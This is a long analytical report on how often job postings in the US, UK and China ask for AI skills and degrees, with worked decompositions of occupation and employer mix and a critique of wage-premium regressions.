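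Sixth Tone, a Chinese news site, reports that nearly half of AI-related roles on the recruitment site Liepin required a master's degree or doctorate, compared with fewer than 5 percent of all positions. By these figures, the AI share of graduate-level postings is about ten times the AI share of all postings, compared with about three times in the Atlanta Fed's US data. The actual difference between the countries may be smaller, because Liepin's "AI-related roles" may be mainly specialist jobs, while the US figures include any posting that lists at least one AI skill.

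It matters that both of Liepin's percentages come from the same site. Only 1.7 percent of the 752.6 million postings in Chen, Fang and colleagues' *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* (2026), which covers China's five leading recruitment platforms, required a graduate degree. Comparing Liepin's AI roles with that figure instead would raise the ratio from about ten to nearly thirty. The paper's postings have one advantage over American ones, because most of the 34.2 percent without an education requirement explicitly accept any level of education.

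In 2024, 4.7 percent of US postings for bachelor's-level jobs called for AI skills. *AI skills required for 4 out of 10 graduate jobs in China* (Ma, 2026) reports a much higher share, citing a recruitment portal. "Graduate jobs" here most likely means jobs for new university graduates, including those with only a bachelor's degree. Such a wide gap is probably due more to different definitions of AI skills and different selections of jobs than to a difference in demand.

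## How occupation and employer mix shape the differences

In the US, the share of postings in which employers ask for AI skills is nine times as high for jobs requiring a bachelor's degree as for those requiring a high school diploma. This is partly because the two groups of postings are for different jobs. Employers ask for degrees when hiring software developers but not warehouse packers, for example, and a warehouse would be unlikely to ask packers for machine learning skills even if it required a degree. The rest of the gap arises because employers ask for AI skills more often in bachelor's-level postings even when the occupation is the same.

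### Splitting the gap in two

The AI share of a degree level is a weighted average of the AI shares of its occupations:

AI share of a level = Σ (w × a)

Here *w* is an occupation's share of the postings at that level, *a* is the AI share of those postings, and Σ is the sum over all occupations.

Demographers face the same problem when they compare death rates in a young town and an old one. Evelyn Kitagawa, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, published a solution in 1955, which Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, set out in modern notation. Applied to two degree levels, A and B, it splits the gap into two parts that add up exactly:

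mix effect = Σ (w_B − w_A) × (a_A + a_B) ÷ 2

within-occupation effect = Σ (a_B − a_A) × (w_A + w_B) ÷ 2

The method needs only the percentages for each occupation and degree level, so people without access to the postings could apply it to a published table. Oaxaca and Sierminska show that a standard regression method gives the same answer when the outcome is yes-or-no, such as whether a posting asks for AI skills, and the data are sorted into categories.

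The following example has two occupations and two degree levels. All the numbers are invented for illustration.

| Occupation | Below bachelor's: share of postings | Below bachelor's: AI share | Bachelor's or higher: share of postings | Bachelor's or higher: AI share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | 4% | 6% | 20% | 14% |
| All other jobs | 96% | 0.5% | 80% | 2.5% |
| Total | 100% | 0.72% | 100% | 4.80% |

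The gap is 4.08 percentage points. How much of it comes from the mix depends on which group serves as the standard.

| Question | Mix effect | Within-occupation effect | Mix as share of gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| What if the lower level had the graduate mix of jobs? | 0.88 points | 3.20 points | 22% |
| Kitagawa's average of the two | 1.36 points | 2.72 points | 33% |
| What if the graduate level had the lower level's mix? | 1.84 points | 2.24 points | 45% |

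If the lower level had the graduate mix of jobs, its AI share would rise from 0.72 to 1.60 percent. If the graduate level had the lower level's mix, its AI share would fall from 4.80 to 2.96 percent. The second change is about twice as large because 14 percent of computing postings at the graduate level ask for AI skills, compared with 6 percent at the lower level, so moving postings out of computing has a larger effect there. Both are valid estimates of the effect of job mix. Kitagawa also offered a three-part version, which here attributes 0.88 percentage points of the gap to mix, 2.24 to differences within occupations and 0.96 to the interaction of the two.

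The choice of occupational categories can matter even more than the choice of standard. Suppose that "all other jobs" combines office professionals with manual and service jobs, and that employers ask for AI skills in 4 percent of office professional postings at both degree levels but in no manual or service postings. If office professionals account for 12 percent of all postings at the lower level and 50 percent at the higher one, the totals in the example stay the same. But the mix effect, using Kitagawa's averages, rises from 1.36 to 3.12 points, or 76 percent of the gap. The broad category had hidden a difference between occupations, most of which had looked like employers expecting more of graduates in the same occupation.

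### What the Atlanta Fed's chart shows

US demand for AI skills is concentrated in computing jobs. Galeano and colleagues found that the AI share of computer and mathematical postings rose from 1.6 percent in 2010 to 12.3 percent in 2024. Only four other broad groups exceeded 2 percent: architecture and engineering, business and finance, management, and the sciences. Twelve groups were below 1 percent, including sales, production, food service and healthcare practitioners. AI postings made up 1.7 percent of all postings nationally. If computing made up 7 percent of all postings, as it did in the National Labor Exchange data for 2025, it would account for about half of those AI postings.

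To see whether growth below the bachelor's level was confined to computing, Galeano and colleagues plotted each occupation group's AI share in 2024 against its annual growth since 2010. They plotted postings below the bachelor's level separately from those at or above it, and compared every group with the same national benchmarks, an AI share of 1.7 percent and growth of 8.6 percent a year.

| Postings below the bachelor's level | AI share, 2024 | Annual growth, 2010–2024 | Above which benchmark |
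|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 6.2% | 14% | Both |
| Architecture and engineering | 2.4% | 6% | Share only |
| Management | 0.7% | 9% | Growth only |
| All other groups | Below 1.7% | Below 8.6% | Neither |

At the bachelor's level and above, seven groups passed both benchmarks and one passed neither. Graduates with AI skills therefore have a wider choice of occupations than people without a bachelor's degree, for whom most of the demand is in computing.

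However, the contrast between seven groups and one partly results from the benchmarks. An AI share of 1.7 percent is a low benchmark for graduate postings, which average close to 5 percent, and a high one for postings that average between 0.5 and 1.4 percent. Far fewer graduate groups would stand out if they were compared with the average for their own degree level. The growth benchmark may also be misleading, because it measures growth in the AI share, while the note to the chart indicates that the dots show growth in the number of AI postings. If so, a group could exceed the benchmark simply by advertising more jobs.

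Differences between broad occupation groups can't explain the whole gap between degree levels, because there is also a gap within computing. Computing postings below the bachelor's level had an AI share of 6.2 percent, about half the 12.3 percent for all computing postings, so the remaining computing postings must have averaged more than 12.3 percent. Some of this difference probably reflects the mix of jobs within computing, which includes both help-desk technicians and data scientists.

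Galeano and colleagues conclude that computing and management drove the growth at the associate level, but the evidence for management is weak. If the growth rates refer to the share of postings that ask for AI skills, that share rose from about 0.2 to 0.7 percent for management postings below the bachelor's level, and from about 1.1 to 2.4 percent for the supposedly slow-growing engineering group. Which group contributed more depends on how many postings each had. The study doesn't give the number of postings by occupation and degree level, so readers can't calculate the effect of occupation mix from the chart.

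### Broad groups and detailed occupations

AI demand looks more widespread when occupations are divided into narrower categories. *Occupational Convergence or Divergence?* (2026) sorts AI postings in ten countries into five broad occupation groups, finds that science, technology and engineering jobs dominate, and concludes that demand for AI skills remains within a technical core. Mohnen and Lee use detailed US occupations and emphasize that demand has spread to nearly a quarter of them.

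Both can be right, because an occupation such as proofreading can have a high AI share and still account for very few of all AI postings, and an occupation needs an AI share of only 1 percent to be counted. The spread has also favored graduates. Outside computing, the occupations with the highest AI shares in Mohnen and Lee's data include biological scientists, bioengineers, economists and financial risk specialists, most of which require a degree.

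But a degree requirement and demand for AI skills don't always go together. In their UK data, Bone and colleagues calculated both for 26 occupation groups, including these:

| UK occupation group, 2018 to mid-2024 | AI share | Share requiring a bachelor's degree or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Science, research, engineering and technology | 2.43% | 15.42% |
| Business and public service | 1.77% | 12.95% |
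| Business, media and public service | 0.90% | 19.43% |
| Teaching and other education | 0.47% | 20.45% |
| Health | 0.14% | 19.11% |
| Transport and mobile machine drivers | 0.11% | 1.19% |

Health employers mention degrees more often than technology employers do, but they ask for AI skills about as rarely as employers of drivers. A hiring boom in hospitals would therefore lower the share of graduate postings that ask for AI skills, even if technology companies didn't change their requirements.

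More recent US figures are higher, though they use different categories. *Tech for Non-Tech Workers* (Tuohy-Farmer, Lowney and Hatton, 2026) puts the AI share of information technology postings at 20 percent, the highest of any group in Lightcast's data. Indeed Hiring Lab found AI terms in at least 20 percent of Indeed postings in software development, IT systems and scientific research at the end of 2025, but in 6 percent of accounting postings. The share in marketing rose from 8.4 to 14.9 percent during 2025.

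### Holding the mix of jobs fixed

The mix of jobs also changes over time. To remove its effect from the UK's AI share, Bone and colleagues gave each occupation the same weight in every period. They calculated the AI share of each occupation in each quarter, at a level of detail finer than the 26 groups above, and then averaged these shares using each occupation's size over the whole period from the start of 2018 to mid-2024:

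adjusted AI share in a quarter = Σ (occupation's share of postings in 2018–2024 × its AI share in that quarter)

The unadjusted UK series fell sharply in 2022, a drop attributed to layoffs in the technology industry. The adjusted series also fell, but by less, so some of the drop came from employers advertising fewer technology jobs and some from a lower AI share within occupations. The adjustment doesn't account for changes in the mix of jobs within an occupation category, such as employers cutting machine learning engineers but keeping other programmers.

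A researcher could apply the same technique to education levels by giving high school, associate and bachelor's postings one common set of occupational weights and recalculating the AI share of each. But where a level has almost no postings in an occupation, such as high school postings for economists, the AI share for that occupation can't be estimated reliably.

Researchers can also use weights from data outside the postings. To estimate how many people can build and maintain AI systems, the OECD measured how intensively employers seek AI skills in each occupation's postings, then weighted the results by the number of people employed in that occupation. Employment weights correct for the excess of computing jobs in online postings and are suitable for studying the workforce, while posting weights are suitable for studying what applicants will find advertised.

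In the United States, changes in occupation mix and changes within occupations have recently moved the AI share of postings in opposite directions. Indeed Hiring Lab reports that at the end of 2025, technology postings with AI terms were about 45 percent above their February 2020 level, while all technology postings were 34 percent below theirs. The AI share within technology therefore more than doubled (1.45 ÷ 0.66 = 2.2). But technology jobs made up a smaller share of all postings than before, so technology postings with AI terms grew by only about 37 percent as a share of all postings (1.45 ÷ 1.06, where 1.06 is total postings relative to February 2020). AI postings of all kinds rose by 134 percent over the same period, so they grew faster outside technology than within it.

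### A few employers post most of the AI jobs

Employers differ as much as occupations do. The same formula applies to them, where *w* is an employer's share of the postings at a degree level and *a* is the AI share of its postings. Indeed Hiring Lab found that 1 percent of hiring firms accounted for almost 90 percent of US AI postings in 2025. Large firms were also far more likely to post at least one AI job.

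| Firms ranked by number of postings on Indeed | Share with at least one AI posting, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Smallest third | 1.3% |
| Middle third | 2.0% |
| Largest third | 11.1% |
| Largest 1% | 49.9% |

Firm size alone explains some of this concentration. A firm with 5,000 postings has many more chances to mention AI than a firm with two, and large firms account for a large part of all postings, though the lab doesn't say how large. If the 1 percent of firms with 90 percent of the AI postings also had 60 percent of all postings, their postings would mention AI six times as often as other firms' postings. That is a big difference, but much smaller than it appears from the 90 percent figure alone.

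Liu and Webber make a more direct comparison using Lightcast data for 2023 to 2025. AI postings made up 1.6 percent of postings across all firms, 2.5 percent at firms with at least 300 postings, and 8.6 percent at firms that had ever posted an AI job. Indeed's figure for adopting firms is far higher, about 41 percent in late 2025. This is probably mainly because Indeed counts a firm as an adopter only in periods when it posts an AI job, while Liu and Webber also include the same firm's months without one. Indeed's figure is also an average across firms, so a company whose only posting mentions AI counts as much as one with thousands of postings.

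Because so few employers are involved, the way one of them words its postings can change a comparison between degree levels. Suppose a hospital chain accounts for 1 percent of associate-degree postings, and none of them mention AI. If the chain adds a line about AI tools to its standard text, the AI share at that level rises from 1.4 to 2.4 percent. Bachelor's postings would then be 2.0 times as likely to mention AI as associate-degree postings, down from 3.4 times. Researchers can check for this by leaving out the largest employers one at a time and recalculating the shares.

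Leading employers influence both how many AI workers are in demand and what kind. The OECD found that the US firms with the most AI postings were more likely than other AI employers to want workers who combined technical expertise with leadership, innovation and problem-solving. A list of the skills employers want from AI specialists may therefore mostly reflect what a few big companies want.

### Comparing postings from the same employer

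The strictest comparison is of how often AI skills appear in one employer's postings for one occupation, between those that require a bachelor's degree and those that don't. In a hypothetical example, a software company advertises for developers and a hospital for nurses.

| Employer and job | Bachelor's postings | With AI skills | Associate postings | With AI skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software company, developers | 1,000 | 200 (20%) | 100 | 18 (18%) |
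| Hospital, nurses | 1,000 | 0 (0%) | 900 | 0 (0%) |
| Total | 2,000 | 200 (10%) | 1,000 | 18 (1.8%) |

Overall, the bachelor's postings are more than five times as likely as the associate-degree postings to ask for AI skills, but the difference is only 2 percentage points at the software company and zero at the hospital. Almost all of the overall 8.2-point gap comes from the fact that most of the associate-degree postings are for nurses. With real data, researchers would use a regression with a separate baseline, called a fixed effect, for each pair of employer and occupation to estimate the average difference between degree levels within those pairs.

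Such a comparison would also remove some false matches. If a company calls itself "AI-first" in every advertisement, the slogan affects all its postings equally and cancels out. Galeano and colleagues don't make this comparison, so we can't tell from their figures how much of the gap would remain.

Related research suggests that the effect of controlling for employer and occupation is hard to predict. In *AI and Jobs*, Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2021) studied whether US establishments whose jobs involved more tasks that AI could perform went on to post more AI jobs between 2010 and 2018. They excluded the information and professional services sectors, which supply AI to others. A one standard deviation increase in this exposure to AI, roughly the difference between finance and mining, was associated with about 16 percent more AI vacancies. The figure fell to 9 percent when they compared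 establishments in the same industry with similar firm size and location, but was about 17 percent when they compared establishments of the same firm. Controlling for ten broad occupation categories lowered each of the last two estimates by about a fifth.

In their Chinese data, Chen and colleagues found that comparing each firm with itself over time barely changed the relationship between its AI capability and the number of skills in its postings. Neither study compares degree levels, but together they show that accounting for the employer can strengthen a relationship or leave it almost unchanged, not only weaken it.

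Comparing postings only within the same employer and occupation would leave out much of what a degree does for a job seeker. People get bachelor's degrees partly to enter occupations and companies that rarely hire anyone without one, so a student choosing between programs needs the unadjusted shares of postings that ask for AI skills. The adjusted difference shows only whether employers tend to ask for AI skills and a degree together within the same job. It also relies on employers that advertise one occupation at several degree levels, and these employers may be unusual. Even these employers' postings may differ in seniority, with a bachelor's degree required only for the senior roles.

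Data on employers can also be misleading. In the UK postings that Bone and colleagues used, about 52 percent of those with a known industry were in administration and support services, largely because that category includes recruitment firms. An agency might advertise jobs for both a bank and a warehouse, and a fixed effect for the agency would treat them as the same employer.

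## Whether AI postings ask for degrees more or less often

The share of jobs requiring a degree that also call for AI skills can be very different from the share of AI jobs that require a degree. In the United Kingdom, about a third of AI postings state a formal educational requirement, but probably only about 3 percent of all postings with such a requirement ask for AI skills.

The student needs the share of graduate postings that ask for AI skills, which Galeano and colleagues calculated for the United States. The programmer needs the share of AI postings that require a degree.

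### Converting one share into the other

Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, connects the two. The AI share of postings with a requirement is the overall AI share multiplied by the ratio of two percentages: AI postings with a requirement and all postings with one. In the UK data from Bone and colleagues, those with a requirement are nearly 33 percent of AI postings and about 12 percent of others. If the overall AI share is 1 percent, 100,000 postings divide up like this:

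| | Requirement stated | None stated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI postings | 330 | 670 | 1,000 |
| Other postings | 11,880 | 87,120 | 99,000 |
| All postings | 12,210 | 87,790 | 100,000 |
| AI share | 2.7% | 0.8% | 1.0% |

AI postings are nearly three times as likely as other postings to state an educational requirement. But AI postings are 1 percent of all postings, so they make up only 2.7 percent of those with a requirement.

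The 2.7 percent figure depends on the share of all postings assumed to be AI postings. The consulting firm PwC, in *Two Futures for Jobs in an AI era* (2026), puts that share at 2.2 percent for the UK in 2025. If the 33 and 12 percent figures still hold, AI postings now make up about 5.8 percent of postings with a stated requirement and 1.7 percent of the rest.

One measure of the link between AI skills and education stays the same whatever the AI share is, and in whichever direction a study reports its results. This is the odds ratio:

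(0.33 ÷ 0.67) ÷ (0.12 ÷ 0.88) = 3.6

Researchers can use it to compare a study that reports the share of postings at each degree level that ask for AI skills with one that reports the share of AI postings that ask for a degree.

In the Atlanta Fed's 2024 data, about 66 percent of private-sector AI postings required at least a bachelor's degree. AI postings made up about 4.8 percent of postings at that level and 1.7 percent of all postings. If the 66 percent is roughly right for all employers, Bayes' rule implies that about 23 percent of all US postings required at least a bachelor's degree (0.66 × 1.7 ÷ 4.8), a little above the 19.3 percent that Indeed found on its own site in 2025. US AI postings therefore asked for a bachelor's degree nearly three times as often as US postings in general, which is close to the UK ratio for any formal requirement. The US odds ratio, between 6 and 7, is higher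 than the UK one, though the two countries' figures cover different qualifications.

### A higher requirement in almost every field

Much of this gap must come from the kinds of jobs that involve AI. Hatton and Milde partly account for this by comparing postings within the same career area, and only for US jobs that have usually required a college degree. AI postings still asked for a four-year degree more often in almost every area, and had done so for years. The one exception in 2025 was community and social services, where 54.7 percent of AI postings and 54.8 percent of all postings required a degree. The gap is narrowing in some areas but widening in healthcare. More than half of the AI postings were outside the technology industry, so the pattern isn't confined to software companies.

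Career areas are still broad, however, and the gap could disappear if Hatton and Milde compared postings for the same job.

Some of the UK gap may also arise because employers write AI postings in more detail. Bone and colleagues found that AI postings list 15 to 16 skills on average, while the average posting lists about five. Employers who write such detailed postings are probably also more likely to mention education, which most British employers leave out. If so, the gap between 33 and 12 percent is larger than the difference in what employers require.

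### A falling requirement

The share of UK AI postings with a formal requirement fell five percentage points, from 36 percent in 2018 to about 31 percent in 2023. This is a relative drop of about 14 percent; the published figure of 15 percent presumably comes from unrounded data. CIO Dive, a news site for technology managers, reports that mentions of university requirements "fell 15%", which readers could mistake for a drop of 15 percentage points or a drop in the number of postings.

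The number of British AI postings that stated a formal qualification requirement probably didn't fall much, if at all, relative to the whole market. AI postings' share of all postings grew by 21 percent between 2018 and 2023, so for every 100 AI postings in 2018 there were 121 in 2023, after adjusting for the size of the market. Those with a formal requirement went from 36 to about 37.5, and those without one from 64 to about 83.5. Postings that stated no requirement therefore made up more than nine-tenths of the growth.

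It isn't clear how much of this decline is specific to AI, because Bone and colleagues don't report the trend for other postings. If employers were dropping educational requirements for all kinds of jobs, AI postings would show a decline too.

Hatton and Milde compare degree requirements across US jobs in information technology and computer science, which they divide into AI engineers, other AI jobs and jobs without AI skills. Since 2019, degree requirements have risen for jobs without AI skills but fallen for AI engineers and for AI jobs as a whole, with a clear decline since 2024. A general move away from requiring degrees therefore can't explain the difference.

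Even so, AI postings in computing ask for degrees more often than the others do. The gap has narrowed because the share asking for a degree has fallen among AI postings and risen among the others. In the UK, 31 percent of AI postings have a degree requirement, compared with 12 percent of other postings. If the AI share kept falling by one point a year, it would take another 19 years to reach 12 percent. Someone without a degree may therefore find AI employers becoming more open but still face a degree requirement more often than in other jobs.

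### Are AI applicants too scarce for employers to insist on degrees?

Bone and colleagues attribute the UK decline to a shortage of qualified people. Universities have only recently created many of the relevant courses, so an employer who insists on a degree in the field has few applicants. By asking for particular skills instead, the employer can also consider people who learned them at work or online. This is the main argument that AI is encouraging skills-based hiring, in which employers select for specific abilities and rely less on formal qualifications.

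There is some evidence of a shortage. *Pay and Beyond* cites an OECD estimate that people with specialized AI skills make up only about 1 percent of the workforce. It also finds that US AI postings advertise remote work and parental leave more often than comparable postings, which could be because employers are competing for applicants. But AI postings advertise paid leave and tuition assistance only about as often as comparable postings.

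The timing of the UK decline in degree requirements fits a shortage of applicants less well. PwC's *The Fearless Future* (2025) counted 188,000 UK AI postings in 2022 and 129,000 in 2023, a year after layoffs in the technology industry. Applicants should have become easier to find, which would normally lead employers to ask for more education. There were still 50 percent more AI postings than in 2018, so applicants may have been scarce compared with that year. Annual figures for the share of postings that require a degree would help, because a shortage should have pushed that share to its lowest point around 2022.

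The US computing figures fit the argument better. Software postings have been far below their 2022 peak, so employers have probably had plenty of ordinary programmers to choose from and could ask for degrees. If people with AI skills remained scarce, degree requirements would rise in ordinary programming postings and fall in AI postings, as Hatton and Milde found. They don't measure the supply of applicants, though, so this is only a plausible explanation.

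A missing degree requirement is also weak evidence of skills-based hiring, because the employer may still prefer graduates. CIO Dive cites research by the Burning Glass Institute and Harvard Business School, which found that about 45 percent of companies that had announced they were dropping degree requirements did not meaningfully change whom they hired. However, the hiring experiment in *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects* (2026) suggests that AI skills can partly offset the disadvantage of having less education.

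### AI skills added to graduate jobs

A shortage might explain why AI postings ask for degrees less often than they used to, but not why they still ask more often than other postings. Hatton and Milde suggest that employers often add AI skills to a job that already requires a degree. A bank that wants its financial analysts to use machine learning still wants them to understand finance, so it keeps the degree requirement and adds a line about AI.

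They also suggest that employers may add AI skills to an old job description without reconsidering the rest, so the degree requirement stays out of habit. Researchers can't tell the two explanations apart from a single posting, since both produce the old requirement with a new skill beside it. They could learn more by following one employer's postings for the same job title over time. If the degree requirement stayed the same when the employer added AI skills, they could rule out a deliberate change to it, but they would still have to ask the employer whether the job needs a degree.

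Neither explanation accounts for a decline. If an employer doesn't revise the education line, the requirement stays the same. Unrevised job descriptions could slow a decline that has another cause, and perhaps have done so in computing, but Hatton and Milde say they can't tell from their data which explanation is right.

### A changing mix of AI jobs

The degree share of AI postings can also fall because AI spreads to jobs that never required a degree. Suppose there are 100 AI postings for data scientists, 80 of which require a degree. If employers then add AI skills to 50 postings for sales staff, 20 of which require a degree, the degree share falls from 80 to 67 percent, even though no employer has dropped a degree requirement.

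Demand has grown faster for AI jobs that ask for less advanced AI skills. PwC divides AI postings into "developer" jobs, which ask for advanced AI skills, and "user" jobs, which ask only for AI literacy or applied skills. In the UK, user postings grew by 65.8 percent in 2025 and developer postings by 21.6 percent. PwC found a smaller difference in the United States, where user postings grew by 68.1 percent and developer postings by 50.2 percent.

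But this shift is too small to have much effect in one year. Based on PwC's UK numbers, developer jobs fell from about 11 to 8 percent of AI postings. If 80 percent of developer postings and 60 percent of user postings required a degree, the change would lower the degree share of AI postings by about half a percentage point. A shift within user jobs, say from data analysts to office managers, could matter more because there are many more user jobs.

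The older UK data show little sign of such a spread between 2018 and 2023. Bone and colleagues found no significant increase in demand for AI skills across their nine broad occupation groups. In US computing, the requirement fell among AI engineers too, so a shift from engineers to other AI jobs can't fully explain the decline there. But the work done by "AI engineers" may also have changed, with more people connecting existing models to company software and fewer designing new ones.

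A shift toward smaller employers doesn't seem to explain much either. According to *Pay and Beyond*, the AI share of US postings at companies in the S&P 500, an index of large listed firms, rose from 2–3 percent before the end of 2022 to around 7 percent by the end of 2025. The share roughly tripled to around 3 percent at small and medium-sized firms, and at large firms outside the index. Because growth was proportionally similar in all three groups, each still accounts for about the same part of AI postings, unless the groups' shares of total postings changed.

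Individual employers could matter more. Bone and colleagues mention that IBM has made more than half of its US openings skills-based, with no four-year degree required. One percent of hiring firms post almost 90 percent of US AI jobs on Indeed, so a few policies like IBM's could lower the share of AI postings that ask for a degree even if most employers changed nothing.

### AI-exposed occupations are a different group

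Claims that AI is making degrees less important often rest on data about AI exposure, an estimate of how far AI could do or assist with an occupation's tasks. PwC calculates exposure in *Two futures for jobs in an AI era* (2026) using a method developed by Felten and co-authors. Experts rate how well ten kinds of AI application can perform 52 human abilities, such as written comprehension. PwC then weights these ratings by how much each occupation relies on each ability and converts the result to a scale from 0 to 1. Lawyers score 0.974 because their work depends heavily on language and reasoning.

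Every posting for a lawyer therefore counts as highly exposed, even if it never mentions AI. In 2025, PwC counted 13.7 million US postings in the most exposed quarter of occupations, but fewer than 1.2 million AI postings across all occupations. Even if all the AI postings were in that quarter, at least 91 percent of its postings wouldn't ask for AI skills.

PwC's 2025 edition compared degree requirements by occupations' exposure to AI. It divided exposed occupations into "augmented" ones, where AI mainly supports human judgment (such as surgeons and judges), and "automated" ones, where AI can do many of the tasks (such as programmers and customer service staff).

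| Occupations | Require a degree, 2019 | Require a degree, 2024 | Change in points | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 countries, augmented | 66% | 59% | −7 | −11% |
| 11 countries, automated | 53% | 44% | −9 | −17% |
| 11 countries, less exposed half | 16% | 11% | −5 | −31% |
| United States, more exposed half | 63% | 53% | −10 | −16% |
| United States, less exposed half | 13% | 12% | −1 | −8% |
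| United Kingdom, more exposed half | 64% | 56% | −8 | −13% |

PwC concludes that demand for degrees is falling especially quickly in exposed jobs. Across the 11 countries, that is true in percentage points but not in relative terms, because degree requirements in the less exposed half fell by nearly a third. In the United States, PwC found a faster fall in exposed occupations by both measures, although those occupations still required degrees about four times as often as the rest.

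These percentages are much higher than the UK figures from Bone and colleagues, partly because PwC's international calculation leaves out postings with no education data. Degree requirements in the more exposed half of UK occupations fell by about 13 percent between 2019 and 2024, close to the 14 percent fall in UK AI postings between 2018 and 2023. Degree requirements in AI postings may therefore have fallen as part of a wider change in professional hiring, though the years and definitions don't match exactly.

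PwC suggests three possible causes: AI makes expert knowledge easier to acquire, skills change so fast that degrees become outdated, and employers who need AI skills also consider people without formal training. The exposure figures can't be used to test the third, because they don't separate postings that ask for AI skills from those that don't.

PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026) doesn't update the degree figures. It divides exposed jobs into "professionalised" ones, where AI takes over the simpler tasks, and "democratised" ones, where AI takes over the tasks that need more expertise. This classification is based on the work itself, so it doesn't show whether employers ask for degrees. Software developers count as democratised, for example, yet Hatton and Milde found that degree requirements had risen in US computing jobs that didn't ask for AI skills. PwC also recalculated its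 exposure scores for 2026, so some occupations may have moved between the more and less exposed halves. New degree figures would show a trend only if they used the same scores for every year.

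## What posted wages can and cannot show

An employer who can't find enough people with AI skills can drop a degree requirement, as some UK employers seem to have done, or offer more money. Pay is another sign of how much employers want these skills. In the best-known estimate, Bone and colleagues report that UK postings asking for AI skills offer 23 percent more than similar postings that don't. The World Economic Forum's *These 3 charts show how AI is affecting wages, job quality* (2026) compares this with 13 percent for a master's degree and 8 percent for a bachelor's, and concludes that AI skills now bring higher immediate returns than formal qualifications.

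The 23 percent comes from salaries that some employers chose to advertise, for jobs that differ in many ways besides AI. The article describes it as something that candidates with AI skills command, but the data don't cover candidates.

### The UK regression, term by term

Bone and colleagues fitted this equation to UK postings:

log(pay) = constant + b₁ × AI + b₂ × degree level + b₃ × experience + year + region + industry + occupation + error

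Pay is the advertised salary. AI is 1 for an AI posting and 0 for any other. Degree level is a set of yes-or-no terms, one for each qualification, with postings that state no qualification as the baseline. Experience is the number of years of experience the employer asks for. The next terms account for average pay differences between years, 12 regions, 16 industries and nine broad occupation groups, and the error term covers everything else.

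Because the equation explains the logarithm of pay, each coefficient *b* needs converting into a percentage:

percentage difference = (e^b − 1) × 100

| Term | Coefficient | Difference in posted pay |
|---|---|---|
| At least one AI skill | 0.23 | 26% |
| HNC or HND (technical qualification) | 0.08 | 8% |
| Bachelor's degree | 0.08 | 8% |
| Master's degree | 0.13 | 14% |
| Doctorate | 0.33 | 39% |

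The widely quoted percentages are the raw coefficients, which approximate small premiums well but understate large ones. The correct premium is 26 percent for AI skills and 39 percent, rather than 33, for a doctorate.

The gap is far larger without controls. AI postings offered around £50,000 on average, compared with slightly under £30,000 for all postings. Bone and colleagues put the difference at about 75 percent, or 0.56 in logarithms, and the coefficient of 0.23 is about two-fifths of that. Most of the raw gap therefore seems to come from the location, occupation and experience requirements of AI jobs, although the 0.56 and 0.23 figures also cover different sets of postings. Stated education accounts for little of the gap, since the AI coefficient rose only from 0.23 to 0.26 when Bone and colleagues left degree level out of the equation.

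The paper describes the year terms as fixed effects, but the constant of about −51 makes sense only if year entered the equation as a number, with pay rising by a steady 3 percent or so a year. The separate estimates for each year are a useful check, because a straight line can't follow a sudden jump in wages. The AI coefficient was 0.21 in 2018, between 0.24 and 0.26 from 2019 to 2022, and 0.18 in 2023.

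### Is an AI skill worth more than a master's degree?

The coefficient for a master's degree rose from 0.05 in 2022 to 0.16 in 2023, the latest full year, when it was just below the coefficient for AI skills. The value of a master's degree can't have tripled in a year, so the mix of postings that asked for one and stated pay had probably changed.

The 8 percent wage premium for a bachelor's degree probably also understates the pay gap between jobs that need a degree and jobs that don't. It compares postings that name a bachelor's degree with postings that state no qualification. Nearly nine in ten ordinary UK postings state none, and many of these are for jobs that usually go to graduates.

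Controlling for occupation and industry reduces the wage premium for a degree more than the premium for an AI skill. Without controls, postings asking for a bachelor's degree offered more than £35,000, at least 40 percent more than the roughly £25,000 offered in postings with no stated degree. With controls, the degree premium is 8 percent, partly because the regression excludes the extra pay people get when a degree lets them enter better-paid occupation groups.

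AI skills also lead to better-paid occupations, but the nine broad groups in the UK occupational classification are often too coarse to separate these from other jobs. Teachers, nurses and software developers, for example, are all classed as professionals. Part of the AI premium may therefore be the ordinary pay gap between software developers and teachers.

Bone and colleagues also ran the regression separately within 26 narrower occupation groups, with a single term for a bachelor's degree or higher.

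| UK occupation group | AI coefficient | Degree coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Science, engineering and technology associate professionals | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| Business and public service associate professionals | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| Corporate managers and directors | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Science, research, engineering and technology professionals | 0.18 | −0.02 |
| Health and social care associate professionals | 0.16 | 0.32 |
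| Teaching and other education professionals | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Health professionals | 0.04 (not distinguishable from zero) | 0.02 |

The AI coefficient was clearly positive in only half of the 26 groups. Among technology professionals, the group with the highest AI share, it was 0.18, which corresponds to posted wages about 20 percent higher. That group still combines machine learning engineers with other programmers, laboratory scientists and civil engineers.

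Bone and colleagues interpret the premium as a sign that AI skills are scarce, partly because it was larger in occupations where more postings asked for them. Each additional percentage point in an occupation's AI share was associated with an AI coefficient about 0.10 higher. But growth in an occupation's AI share over the previous two years had no relationship with the premium. If employers were raising pay because demand had grown faster than supply, the premium should have been largest where demand had grown fastest. The premium may instead be larger in occupations with many AI postings because those occupations have more specialist AI jobs.

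### Degrees within AI postings

In their main regression, Bone and colleagues assume that an AI skill adds the same percentage to pay at every degree level. To relax this assumption, they estimated the degree coefficients separately for AI postings and for ordinary ones, which ask for neither AI nor environmental skills. They ran these estimates with and without the control for experience.

| Qualification stated | AI postings, no experience control | AI postings, with experience | Ordinary postings, no experience control | Ordinary postings, with experience |
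|---|---|---|---|---|
| HNC or HND | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Bachelor's | −0.09 | −0.02 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Master's | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Doctorate | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Number of postings | 25,286 | 5,542 | 3,819,853 | 882,126 |

Without a control for experience, AI postings that ask for a bachelor's degree offer about 9 percent less pay than AI postings that state no qualification, and asking for a doctorate adds nothing to the offer. The claim that degrees hardly affect pay in AI jobs is based on these estimates.

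A degree requirement can have a negative coefficient even if having a degree doesn't lower anyone's pay. Suppose a company advertises for a senior AI engineer at £80,000, asking for ten years of experience and no particular degree, and for a junior one at £45,000, asking for a bachelor's degree and no experience. In a regression that omits experience, the lower salary would look like an effect of the degree.

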